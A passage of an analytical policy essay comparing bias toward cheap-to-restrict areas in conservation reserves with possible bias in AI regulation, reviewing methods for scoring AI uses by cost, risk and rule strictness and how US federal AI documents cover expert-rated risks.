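| Existing reserves plus new ones on high-risk land | 19.4% |
| Whole network redrawn on low-risk land | 16.0% |
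| Whole network redrawn on high-risk land | 23.2% |

The new low-risk reserves appear to raise connected habitat from 15.2% to 17.0%, but most of that gain comes from assuming that the existing reserves lose no more forest. The new reserves themselves add only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with almost three for new reserves on high-risk land.

The redrawn high-risk network has a less consistent advantage on the other measures. In a 200-generation simulation, it supported about 840 leopards, while every other plan, including the one that added high-risk reserves to the existing network, supported 530 to 650. On one measure of genetic diversity, the redrawn low-risk network did nearly as well as the redrawn high-risk one (0.43 against 0.45), because both had fewer isolated patches than the existing reserves. Macdonald and colleagues acknowledge that no government is likely to redraw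 its network from scratch.

This comparison shows that cheap reserves do little for leopards within ten years, but it can't settle the argument about future threats because the forecast stopped there. The low-risk forest was safe over that period by design, so protecting it was bound to achieve little. The researchers also assumed that new reserves stop all clearing. They designed the high-risk networks as if all land cost the same, though they point out that high-risk land usually costs more.

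A reserve that a government creates as insurance against a future threat works only if it is still protected when the threat arrives, and governments have weakened some remote reserves at just that point. As a possible compromise, Kuempel and colleagues suggest protecting the most intact sites within high-threat ecoregions. These sites are likely to be cheaper and in better condition than their surroundings, yet close enough to the danger for protection to matter soon.

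### A minimum for every part of the reef

The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, off north-eastern Australia, dates from 1975. Its first zoning plans were strongly residual, with no-take zones mainly in remote areas and almost none on the soft seabed where boats trawl for prawns and fish. In 2004 the park authority replaced them with a plan that increased no-take zones from 4.6% to 33.3% of the park.

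The authority first divided the park into 70 bioregions and required no-take zones to cover at least 20% of each. Devillers and colleagues list further rules: each bioregion had to have at least three separate samples in no-take zones, new zones had to exceed a minimum size, and every known habitat needed some protection. Only within these limits did the planners try to keep costs down for fishing crews and other users. They could choose the least valuable fifth of a heavily used bioregion, but they couldn't skip it and protect more unused water elsewhere.

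The planners kept costs low. *The Representative Areas Programme*, the park authority's own summary, reports more than 31,500 public submissions. After hearing objections to the draft and getting better data on where boats trawled, the authority moved about a quarter of the proposed no-take zones, which cut the effect on trawling by a further 49%. The final plan reduced the share of the park open to trawling from 51% to 34%, but it closed only 4.8% of the area boats had trawled in 2003 and less than 1% of the area they had trawled more than once.

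These numbers may show that the new plan was residual too, depending on whether the trawled and untrawled parts of a bioregion contain the same wildlife. If they do, protecting the untrawled part saves a good sample of every species with almost no effect on trawling. If boats avoid some areas because the seabed is rocky, the protected species may differ from the ones that nets catch. Devillers and colleagues say nobody knows which is true. They found that the most heavily trawled bioregions received the least protection, though never less than 20%, and that up to 78% of some bioregions stayed open to trawlers.

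The minimum still made a large difference. In Australia's 2012 national network, which had no such minimum, six of the 38 bioregions got no strict protection, and another 19 got less than 10%. Both plans tried to spare the fishing industry and came from a country with long experience of conservation planning. But the minimum may not have been the only cause of the better result. It may also have been a sign of political will, since a government willing to bind itself is probably more willing to protect busy waters.

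### Three plans for 773 species

The reef authority set its minimums for areas of seabed, whether or not they were under threat. In *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves*, Fleury, O'Hara and colleagues (2026) tried setting targets for the damage itself. They mapped 773 threatened marine species and four threats that reserves can reduce: targeted fishing, bycatch (the accidental capture of other animals), shipping, and habitat loss or degradation. They divided the ocean into 145,894 squares, each 50 kilometres across, and calculated the impact of these threats on each species in every square where it lives.

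To do this, they multiplied the species' vulnerability to each threat by the strength of that threat in the square, then added the four results. For example, if a turtle's vulnerability to bycatch is 0.8 and the strength of bycatch in the square is 0.5, bycatch adds 0.4 to the sum. The sum treats threats as independent, although one may make another worse.

Planning software then chose the set of squares with the lowest total fishing value that met a given target. The reference plan had to protect 30% of each species' range. The impact plan had no range target, but had to remove at least 17.3% of the total impact on each species, because that was the overall reduction the reference plan achieved. The hybrid plan had to meet both targets.

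| Plan | Squares protected | Cost (billion US$) | Total impact removed | Impact removed per billion US$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 43,826 | 10.9 | 17.3% | 1.58% |
| Impact | 17,660 | 6.52 | 19.6% | 3.01% |
| Hybrid | 44,115 | 11.7 | 21.0% | 1.80% |

The reference plan covers 30% of the ocean but removes only 17.3% of the impact. Protecting a random 30% of each species' range would have removed about 30%. The gap arises because the software favored squares with little fishing, which are easier to restrict but have little impact to remove. This is residual protection that arose without any pressure from voters or lobbyists.

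The hybrid plan removes 21.0% of the impact, about a fifth more than the reference plan, for $0.8 billion (roughly 7%) more money and less than 1% more area. It keeps most of the same squares but swaps some that have little fishing for squares with more fishing and bycatch. The extra spending removes another 3.7 percentage points of impact, almost three times as much per dollar as the reference plan's average. The hybrid plan still falls well short of the 30% that random placement would remove, so the impact target corrects only part of the bias. A higher target would correct more of it but cost more.

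The impact plan is the cheapest of the three and still removes more impact than the reference plan, because the damage is concentrated in a relatively small part of the ocean. But it protects only about 12% of the squares, which would leave governments far short of their promise to protect 30%. Fleury and colleagues think it is probably unrealistic because it closes waters that coastal economies depend on. They also don't want planners to abandon intact areas, which are still worth conserving even when there is little damage to prevent.

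All these results come from a model that assumes reserves remove the four threats completely and that boats don't move elsewhere. Andam and colleagues found almost no displacement from Costa Rica's forests, but fishing boats can move more easily than farms. Fleury and colleagues expect that displacement would reduce the benefits of all three plans.

The software minimised cost in every plan, and only the targets differed. Minimising cost can therefore still produce useful reserves. As Devillers and colleagues argue, it does harm when nobody has set a target for what the reserves must protect.

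The target also has to fit the purpose. Spreading reserves evenly across ecoregions barely helps threatened species. In the study by Venter's group, it raised the cost to $24.8 billion a year, more than three times that of the plan that gave weight to those species. Most of the species that gained had very large ranges, while those confined to small areas, which often need protection most, were the most likely to miss out.

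## How could the same bias be tested for in AI rules?

Joppa and Pfaff could test for bias because their data included the land that governments had left unprotected. To do the same for AI law, a researcher would first list AI uses and capabilities without looking at any law. The researcher would then score each item for its risk, the cost of restricting it, and the strictness of the rules that apply to it. Finally, the researcher would compare how strictly governments treat items that are cheap to restrict and items of similar risk that are costly to restrict.

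### Listing the uses

A list of AI uses copied from existing statutes would be the easiest to make, but it would contain only uses that lawmakers had already noticed. It would leave out those that nobody regulates, much as if Joppa and Pfaff had studied only parks. Incident databases, which are public records of harm involving AI, leave out uses that have not yet caused harm.

Company data cover everyday uses better. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sorted the output of its Claude models into more than 30 categories. The most common were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). But a dangerous use that only a few hundred people attempt would not show up in these percentages. A reasonable list would draw on all these sources, add the hazardous abilities that developers test their models for, and list capabilities separately from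 uses.

Once the list of AI uses is complete, the researcher should freeze it, because someone who already knew the result could change that result by splitting one use into several. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to legal documents. The grader records which documents count, with a cut-off date, before giving any scores, so nobody can add a favourable law after seeing a poor result.

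### Measuring cost

Researchers should score each item by how much people would lose if a government banned it outright, imagining the same ban for every item. Compliance costs would be misleading because they depend partly on how strict the actual rules are. Strictly regulated activities would seem harder to give up simply because strict rules are expensive to follow, which could hide a real preference for restricting activities that people would lose little by giving up.

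Estimates of compliance cost also vary widely. For a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites €7,500 for an assessment, while *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites total costs of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Much of the gap depends on whether the estimate includes a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to keep its products up to standard. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* included one and estimated costs of up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized firm. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose study supplied the underlying numbers, objected that only a company without such a system would pay the full cost, which it put at €193,000 to €330,000 for setup and €71,400 a year for maintenance. European Commission staff left quality management systems out of their own estimate because most AI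 companies already had them, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

Estimates of savings have similar problems. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission expected lighter documentation duties for smaller companies to save at least €225 million a year. The Jacques Delors Centre, a European policy think tank, criticised the savings estimates for the EU's wider package of digital reforms as simplistic and one-sided because other effects could outweigh the savings.

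The choice of measure can reverse the result. *AIReg-Bench* cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost. For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that the duties in a European Parliament draft would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build one. A researcher who measured cost as a share of that capital would class the largest models as cheap to regulate, so light rules for them would count against the placement claim. If cost were measured by revenue instead, those models would be among the most expensive items on the list, and light rules for them would support the claim.

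Revenue is closer to what a ban would cost, but companies seldom break it down by use. It may also understate that cost. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, points out that competition may leave most of the economic value of frontier AI with its users rather than its developers.

Counting users or messages captures free services, but it ranks uses differently than revenue does. Programming accounts for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. On Claude.ai, computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in the March Economic Index report by Anthropic (2026). Business demand for coding also helped drive Anthropic's revenue, which the company expected to rise from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the second, according to The Next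 Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Coding's apparent importance therefore depends on the company and the measure, and part of the difference may come from what the companies count. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and its coding product, Codex, and says that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

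Counting messages is also a poor way to measure value. Among work conversations in Anthropic's June data, those that built an app used more than three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. App-building conversations therefore used more than 15 times as many tokens as a typical explanation, but a simple count would give each conversation equal weight.

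Banning nudification apps would look like a large loss if measured by users but a small one if measured by revenue, because the apps were widely downloaded but earned little. Any measure should use data from before the restriction, since a ban that works reduces both revenue and use.

### Measuring risk

Experts can rate risks that have not yet caused recorded harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI specialists to judge 24 risks over the next five years. They answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

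Ranking risks by average severity gives different results from ranking them by worst case. The experts rated dangerous capabilities (3.49) and false information (3.44) almost equally severe on average, but they gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. The order also changes when risks are ranked by concern, as overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity.

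The size of the high-risk group can change just as much. A group made up of every risk with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe has 18 members if organisations and governments carry on as they are, but only five if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the dangers. A test of whether "the highest risks" have binding limits could easily pass with one group and fail with the other.

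These ratings cover broad categories rather than specific uses, so someone still has to decide how much of the risk from "weapons and cyberattacks" to assign to a particular coding tool. The business-as-usual scenario also includes the laws already in force. If one of those laws works, experts may rate the risk it addresses as low, which would make the law look like a strict rule against something harmless. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem in Brazil by measuring land use before the land was protected. An AI test would similarly need ratings made before each rule was introduced.

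Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which risks a law could reduce. Their two scenarios offer a hint, because assuming practical efforts lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, to 12%. They caution that a risk that starts higher may have more room to fall. They also acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

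Recorded incidents are real events, but raw counts of them are hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a count depends on how readily people report harm, how much the AI is used, and how much harm each use does. They searched the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports, for chatbot conversations that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 2025 entries were composite reports covering many cases, so the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. The increase is therefore sixfold in entries but at least 5,000-fold in estimated cases.

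Reporting bias can also make it look as if there is a placement bias. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that more public attention leads to more reports. Profitable, well-known products will therefore tend to look riskier than obscure ones that do equal harm. If a famous product and an obscure one have the same number of recorded incidents, the obscure one is probably more dangerous. A parliament that judged the risks correctly would restrict the obscure product more strictly, and a researcher relying on incident counts would wrongly conclude that it did so because that product was cheaper to restrict.

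Incident counts also miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. Incident counts also treat any catastrophe that hasn't happened as zero, however likely it is. They would therefore support light rules for frontier models, whereas worst-case ratings would suggest that those rules leave a serious gap.

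### Measuring strictness

Each item also needs a score for the strictest rule that applies to it, from no rule through disclosure, safety duties and licences to a ban. The scores show which rules are stricter but not by how much, so a researcher should compare ranks or the share of items at each level rather than average the scores.

Legal force needs a separate score. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) grades each jurisdiction by its highest type of instrument. The EU and South Korea have "hard law", Singapore and Japan have "soft law", and India has a strategy. This grade helps identify binding rules, but it covers a whole jurisdiction and doesn't distinguish a binding duty to publish a document from a binding prohibition. Having a statute isn't enough to establish legal force either. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that Japan's AI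 Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines or criminal penalties for companies.

Prabhakar and colleagues also distinguish an absent rule from one that the grader could not assess, perhaps for lack of a reliable translation. If graders treated both as "no rule", countries with hard-to-find laws would seem to neglect their risks. Prabhakar and colleagues also want graders to score independently and measure their agreement before discussing differences. For this test, it would also help if different people scored cost, risk and strictness, because someone who knows that a government banned a use may rate it as more dangerous for that reason alone.

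### Two invented examples

In the first invented example, a country has 10 high-risk and 10 low-risk AI uses. The table shows how many of each its parliament restricts.

| First invented example | Cheap to restrict | Costly to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Low risk | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| All uses | 8 of 11 (73%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

Parliament restricts cheap-to-restrict uses far more often than costly ones, even among uses of similar risk. The gap is 58 percentage points among high-risk uses and 60 among low-risk uses. If the scores are right, the placement claim holds in this country.

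Chance is an unlikely explanation. If parliament had restricted the same number of uses in each risk group but chosen them by lottery, there would have been a 1 in 84 chance of at least eight of the nine restrictions falling on cheap-to-restrict uses.

How the uses are listed could still distort the result. If someone split the one costly high-risk use that is restricted into four entries, parliament would appear to restrict four of seven such uses, or 57%. The gap in restriction rates between cheap and costly high-risk uses would fall from 58 points to 26 without any change in the law, so the researcher has to finalize the list first.

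The second invented country has 24 uses, 12 of them cheap to restrict and 12 costly.

| Second invented example | Cheap to restrict | Costly to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Low risk | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| All uses | 7 of 12 (58%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

This parliament restricts three-quarters of high-risk uses and one-quarter of low-risk uses, whatever they cost to restrict. It restricts a larger share of the cheap-to-restrict uses overall because two-thirds of them are high-risk, compared with one-third of the costly ones. A critic who looked only at the bottom row could wrongly accuse it of targeting uses because they are cheap to restrict.

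Differences in risk can also hide a bias. Suppose parliament restricted all four high-risk uses that were cheap to restrict and six of the eight that were costly to restrict. Among low-risk uses, it restricted two of the eight cheap ones and none of the four costly ones. Parliament would have restricted half of all cheap uses and half of all costly ones, even though it restricted cheap uses more often at each level of risk. This matters for AI because the most capable models may be both unusually dangerous and unusually expensive to restrict.

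Sorting uses into two risk groups controls for risk only roughly. Within the high-risk group, the uses that are cheap to restrict might still be more dangerous than the costly ones, which could justify part of the gap. More groups would make the comparison fairer but leave fewer uses in each. With enough uses, a researcher could instead fit a statistical model that estimates the effect of cost while holding the risk score fixed, as Joppa and Pfaff did for slope and distance.

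### Severity and prior existence

A second test can use the same scores to check whether the strictest rules fall on the restricted uses that are cheapest to restrict. Joppa and Pfaff did this for land by comparing strict and light reserves. They note that the result may differ from the first test's, because a country could favour steep land for its parks but flat land for the strictest of them. Similarly, a parliament might mostly restrict uses that are cheap to restrict, but ban only the few costly ones.

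This second test works only if a country restricts enough costly-to-restrict uses. The first invented country restricts only one, so comparing it with the eight cheap-to-restrict uses it also restricts would reveal almost nothing. The second country restricts five costly and seven cheap ones, which would allow at least a rough comparison.

A third test is to check whether anyone was doing the banned thing before the ban, which helps show how much the ban changed. The researcher would look for products, users and revenue from before the ban was first publicly proposed, because companies may withdraw a product once they expect a ban. If the use was already common by then, there was at least some activity for the ban to stop.

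Even if a use existed before it was banned, the ban may have had no effect, since people may ignore the law or the use may have been dying out anyway. The researcher would estimate the ban's effect by comparing the use with a similar unrestricted one, or with the same use in a country without a ban, much as Andam and colleagues matched protected forest with unprotected forest. A ban on something nobody was doing is harder to judge, because it may have changed nothing or it may have stopped an industry before it began.

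### Where the comparison with land fails

Closing one valley to loggers leaves the next valley open, but a limit on a general-purpose model can affect everything people do with it. If a model has 30 uses, each worth $1 billion a year, banning one use costs $1 billion a year and banning the model costs $30 billion. A fairer test would therefore compare uses with uses and capabilities with capabilities, although there may be too few rules on capabilities to test them separately.

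Some laws build in the opposite pattern by targeting models that are expensive to develop. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* discusses SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Such thresholds often spare smaller companies from burdensome duties, but they make development spending useless in this test as a measure of what a restriction costs.

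A banned use of AI can also move to another model or country more easily than farming can move to another valley. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that overly strict British rules might deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk. A government might therefore leave a dangerous capability alone because its own law couldn't reduce the threat, rather than because restricting it would cost too much. To separate these two reasons, the researcher should score how much of the risk each government could reduce, as well as how large the risk is.

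Land also changes more slowly than AI. Anthropic expected its revenue to more than double in one quarter, so a use that is cheap to restrict when lawmakers draft a rule may be expensive to restrict by the time the rule applies. A fair test would use the costs and risks that lawmakers could have known about when they decided.

Finally, AI regulation involves far fewer independent decisions. One statute can decide how a dozen uses are treated, so the odds of one in 84 in the first example would overstate the evidence if all nine restrictions came from the same law. Joppa and Pfaff could look for the same pattern in 147 countries, but far fewer countries have binding AI laws, and some of those laws may have been partly copied from others.

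### What would refute each claim

The placement claim would be false if, at each level of risk, lawmakers restricted uses that are costly to restrict at least as often and as strictly as cheap ones. That result should hold across different measures of cost (revenue, compliance cost and number of users) and risk (expert ratings, incidents and worst case), which give nine combinations to test. If lawmakers restrict costly uses less when cost is measured by revenue, but not when it is measured by number of users, the claim is unsettled. Finding no gap between costly and cheap uses also requires enough cases, because in a group of four costly uses, one more restriction raises the rate by 25 percentage points.

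To refute the omission claim, a researcher would have to show that every top risk a law could reduce has a binding limit in force. The researcher would need to decide in advance which risks count as top risks. An enforceable safety duty would count as a binding limit, but a disclosure requirement alone would not. The cost of the limits is irrelevant to this claim.

The claim that restrictions have little effect would be false if most of them ended or prevented substantial activity, compared with similar unrestricted uses or with countries that lack such rules. One effective ban would not refute the claim, even if it covered a use as common as nudification.

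## Do AI rules cover the risks that experts rate highest?

Several studies have measured how much legal and policy documents cover different AI risks. None scored the cost of restrictions, so they can't test on their own whether regulation favors uses that are cheap to restrict. But they show whether governments at least write about the risks that experts consider most severe.

### Sorting a thousand documents

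Most of this work starts from AGORA, an online archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), maintains it. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive is meant to hold every US federal law and regulation on AI since 2020, including proposals. Its coverage of US states and other countries is less complete. When only parts of a long law deal with AI, staff store each of those parts as a separate document.

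Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with CSET to record which of 24 risks each document covers. An earlier MIT project had condensed those risks from 1,725 entries in 74 published frameworks. CSET reports that the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the total had passed 1,000 by April 2026.

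In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a document scores 1 for a risk it never mentions and 2 if it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, without specific measures. To score 3, it must describe measures against the risk with clear procedures, which typically takes a paragraph or more. The model also scored each document's coverage of 14 economic sectors.

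The method was tested on only six documents before it was used to classify a thousand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the document merely uses the language of governance. Its *AI Governance Map* also acknowledges that the model identified "governance failure", which means that rules and oversight fall behind the technology, too poorly to support the conclusion that it was among the most covered risks.

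### The risks that experts rated worst

The expert ratings come from Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 specialists, which used the same 24 risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity alongside Hung and colleagues' counts of US federal documents.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
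|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system pursuing the wrong goals. The second category is roughly about how AI is used and the third about what it can do, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these two overlap.

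The order within the top five means little, because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The experts, who came from 37 countries, each rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. The estimates of catastrophe differ more but are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information.

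A second group is the five risks that experts still gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if governments and organisations made practical efforts to reduce them. Three of the five are also in the first group: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power. The other two, environmental harm and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment, replace competitive dynamics and false information.

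The experts also rated how vulnerable each of the 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Across most risks, they considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

### Breadth, depth and divergence

Hung and colleagues compared these ratings with 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They measured breadth, the share of all documents that mention a risk or sector, and depth, the share of those mentions that score 3. Dangerous capabilities appear in 123 documents, a breadth of 18%. Of those documents, 40 go into enough detail to score 3, a depth of 33%.

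To compare coverage with vulnerability, Hung and colleagues put both on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtract 1 from the experts' median vulnerability rating and divide by 4, so a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 5 becomes 1. Coverage is the share of documents mentioning a risk that also mention the sector. They subtract coverage from the rescaled rating to get the divergence. A positive divergence means that the sector gets less attention than its vulnerability would suggest.

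For example, experts rated finance 5 out of 5 for its vulnerability to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which rescales to (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1.0. About 32 of the 160 documents that mention this risk (20%) also mention finance. The divergence is therefore 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80.

The size of that gap can mislead, because a divergence of zero would require every document about fraud to mention finance, including those on fraud in universities or elections. A law against all AI voice scams would protect bank customers, but it would count as neglecting finance if it never mentioned banks. Hung and colleagues accept that the way divergence is defined makes most scores positive, and they use the scores only to rank sectors.

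Each sector has 24 divergences, one for each risk. Hung and colleagues combine them into one score by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large divergences extra weight. For example, if there were only two risks, divergences of 0.4 and 0.4 would score 0.4, while 0.1 and 0.7 would score 0.5, although both pairs average 0.4. Squaring also removes minus signs, so too much attention to a sector raises its score just as too little does.

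A second version of the score includes depth. It multiplies the sector's share of documents by an adjusted depth, then takes the square root to get coverage. The adjusted depth is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the actual depth, so that brief mentions still count. If none of the documents on finance and fraud went into detail, coverage would be √(0.20 × 0.1), or about 0.14, and the divergence would rise from 0.80 to 0.86. If a quarter did, coverage would be about 0.25 and the divergence would fall to 0.75.

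### Finance and health care

Finance has the largest gap between expert ratings and coverage of any sector when coverage is measured by breadth alone. Experts gave it a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 documents mention it. When depth is included, finance and health care have the two largest gaps. The table shows coverage for eight of the 14 sectors.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of those that go into detail |
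|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 69% |
| Scientific services | 392 | 41% |
| Information | 310 | 45% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 39% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 47 | 26% |
| Accommodation, food and other services | 33 | 6% |

The table only partly fits the idea that federal authorities write mostly about sectors where little money is at stake. Banks and hospitals are large, profitable customers for AI, so their thin coverage is consistent with it. But hotels, restaurants and theatres, where less money is at stake, get even less attention than finance. And the information sector, which Hung and colleagues associate with the development of frontier AI, appears in 45% of all the documents.

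The two most thoroughly covered sectors, public administration and national security, are parts of government. Rules for how an agency buys or tests AI restrict the government's own conduct and may cost private companies very little. AGORA marks which documents apply mainly to government and which to the private sector. Separating the two groups would show how much of this coverage concerns commercial products, but Hung and colleagues did not do so.

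### Dangerous capabilities and toxic content

Federal AI documents cover dangerous capabilities more often than toxic content, such as hate speech or advice that encourages self-harm. Dangerous capabilities appear in 123 documents and toxic content in 38, or 40 and 17 if only detailed coverage counts. This is evidence against a crude version of the suspicion, in which the federal government writes a lot about offensive chatbot output and little about powerful models.

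Of the documents that mention toxic content, 45% cover it in detail, the highest share for any risk. The share for dangerous capabilities is 33%. This is weak evidence that rules treat easier targets more firmly, because only 38 documents mention toxic content and the difference would disappear if the model had scored five of them lower.

Toxic content is also a poor stand-in for cheap-to-restrict uses. MIT's list puts humiliating or sexual images of real people, which nudification apps produce, in the category of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. That category appears in 160 documents, more than mention dangerous capabilities, but the total doesn't show how many of them cover sexual images and how many cover financial fraud.

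In their appendix, Hung and colleagues print the description of fraud beside the name of weapons and cyberattacks, and vice versa. If the counts are also swapped, weapons and cyberattacks appear in 160 documents and fraud in 112, and the 20% in the finance example belongs to the wrong risk. The comparison of dangerous capabilities with toxic content would not change.

A fairer check compares all the top risks with all the others. On average, 120 documents mention each of the five most severe risks, and 107 mention each of the other 19. Federal documents therefore seem to mention the worst risks slightly more often. But this difference depends on competitive dynamics, which 251 documents mention. The other four severe risks average 87, fewer than the 107 for the less severe risks. The model may also have included in the 251 some documents that urge the United States to win the AI race rather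 than warn against racing.

The result reverses for the second group, the five risks that experts thought would remain serious despite practical efforts. On average, only 66 documents mention each of these, compared with 121 for each of the others. The average is low because few documents mention environmental harm (38), inequality and unemployment (36) or concentration of power (21). At most 10 documents cover any of these three in detail, because some may be counted more than once.

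This second comparison supports the suspicion better than the finance result, because limiting these three risks could be very expensive for AI companies. For example, a law might cap the electricity that data centres use or force the largest developers to break up. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Hung and colleagues did not measure cost, and it is harder to write a rule against a broad social harm than against a specific misuse.

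### Proposals, mentions and missing laws

Hung and colleagues count proposals together with laws, although a bill that never passed shows only that somebody in Congress cared about a risk and doesn't restrict anyone. In the wider archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 43% of the documents classed as "hard law" (legally enforceable obligations) had been enacted. Another 46% were defunct, and the rest were still proposals.

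Counting proposed bills together with enacted laws could hide a bias toward regulating uses that are easy to restrict. Suppose members of Congress introduced 50 bills against dangerous capabilities and 10 against toxic content, then passed one on dangerous capabilities and eight on toxic content. Dangerous capabilities would appear to get five times as much attention in a count of all the bills, but eight of the nine enacted laws would concern toxic content.

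Even an enacted document may mention a risk without restricting anything. Detailed coverage is closer to a real rule than a brief mention is, but "measures" can include requiring an agency to study a problem. The 684 documents also vary greatly in importance. A major executive order counts as one document, and so does a section of a flood-forecasting law, cited by Hung and colleagues, that sets up research fellowships and lists AI as a possible topic.

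AGORA leaves out general laws, such as securities regulation, civil rights law and the law of negligence, because they don't directly address AI. For example, it includes a new federal regulation that applies the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to AI, but not the Act itself. This exclusion matters most for finance and health care, which governments already regulate heavily. A bank that uses AI to mislead its customers may break a law that doesn't mention AI. Low coverage could therefore mean that existing rules leave little for an AI law to add, although Hung and colleagues note that those rules may not cover problems such as opaque automated decisions.

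Another weakness is that the experts gave their ratings in late 2025, but the documents go back to January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. An official writing in 2020 could hardly have known which risks experts would rate highest five years later. Counting only recent documents would reduce this problem.

### What Congress enacted

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* excludes proposals and covers 147 AI documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy and authorise military spending. The other 36 came from 19 laws on subjects as varied as energy conservation and airport operations.

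Many of the 147 passages have nothing to do with limiting AI. One requires the Pentagon to design a pilot programme that uses AI to improve the logistics of refuelling aircraft in flight. Another directs the Director of National Intelligence to draft a policy on AI tools that need no programming.

In the second part of its review, the Emerging Technology Observatory found that most of the documents commission studies, assess AI's effects, fund research or training, bring people together, or call for further policy documents. Very few set performance requirements or other concrete requirements for AI systems. The archive also tracks incentives for compliance, such as fines and subsidies, but so few documents included any that the reviewers left incentives out of the analysis.

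The documents mention risks less often than they propose ways to support AI or organise work on it. Among risks, they mention security most often, followed by reliability and safety. One document that addresses harmful content directs the National Science Foundation to support research on detecting fake images and video. This counts as covering a harm, but it doesn't stop anyone from making the fakes.

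Defence law has remained an important route for AI provisions since then. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 37 AI-related sections in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the same act. They report that many are meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards and policies for its own use. The difference between the totals shows how much such counts can depend on the definition of an AI provision.

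For the period it covers, this review is better evidence about binding limits than the study of 684 documents. It suggests that Congress had put few restrictions of any kind on commercial AI by March 2025. With so few restrictions, a bias towards uses that are cheap to restrict would be hard to detect in federal statutes. The review leaves out state laws, where a bias would show up if states had done most of the restricting.

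### One author's scores for 21 instruments

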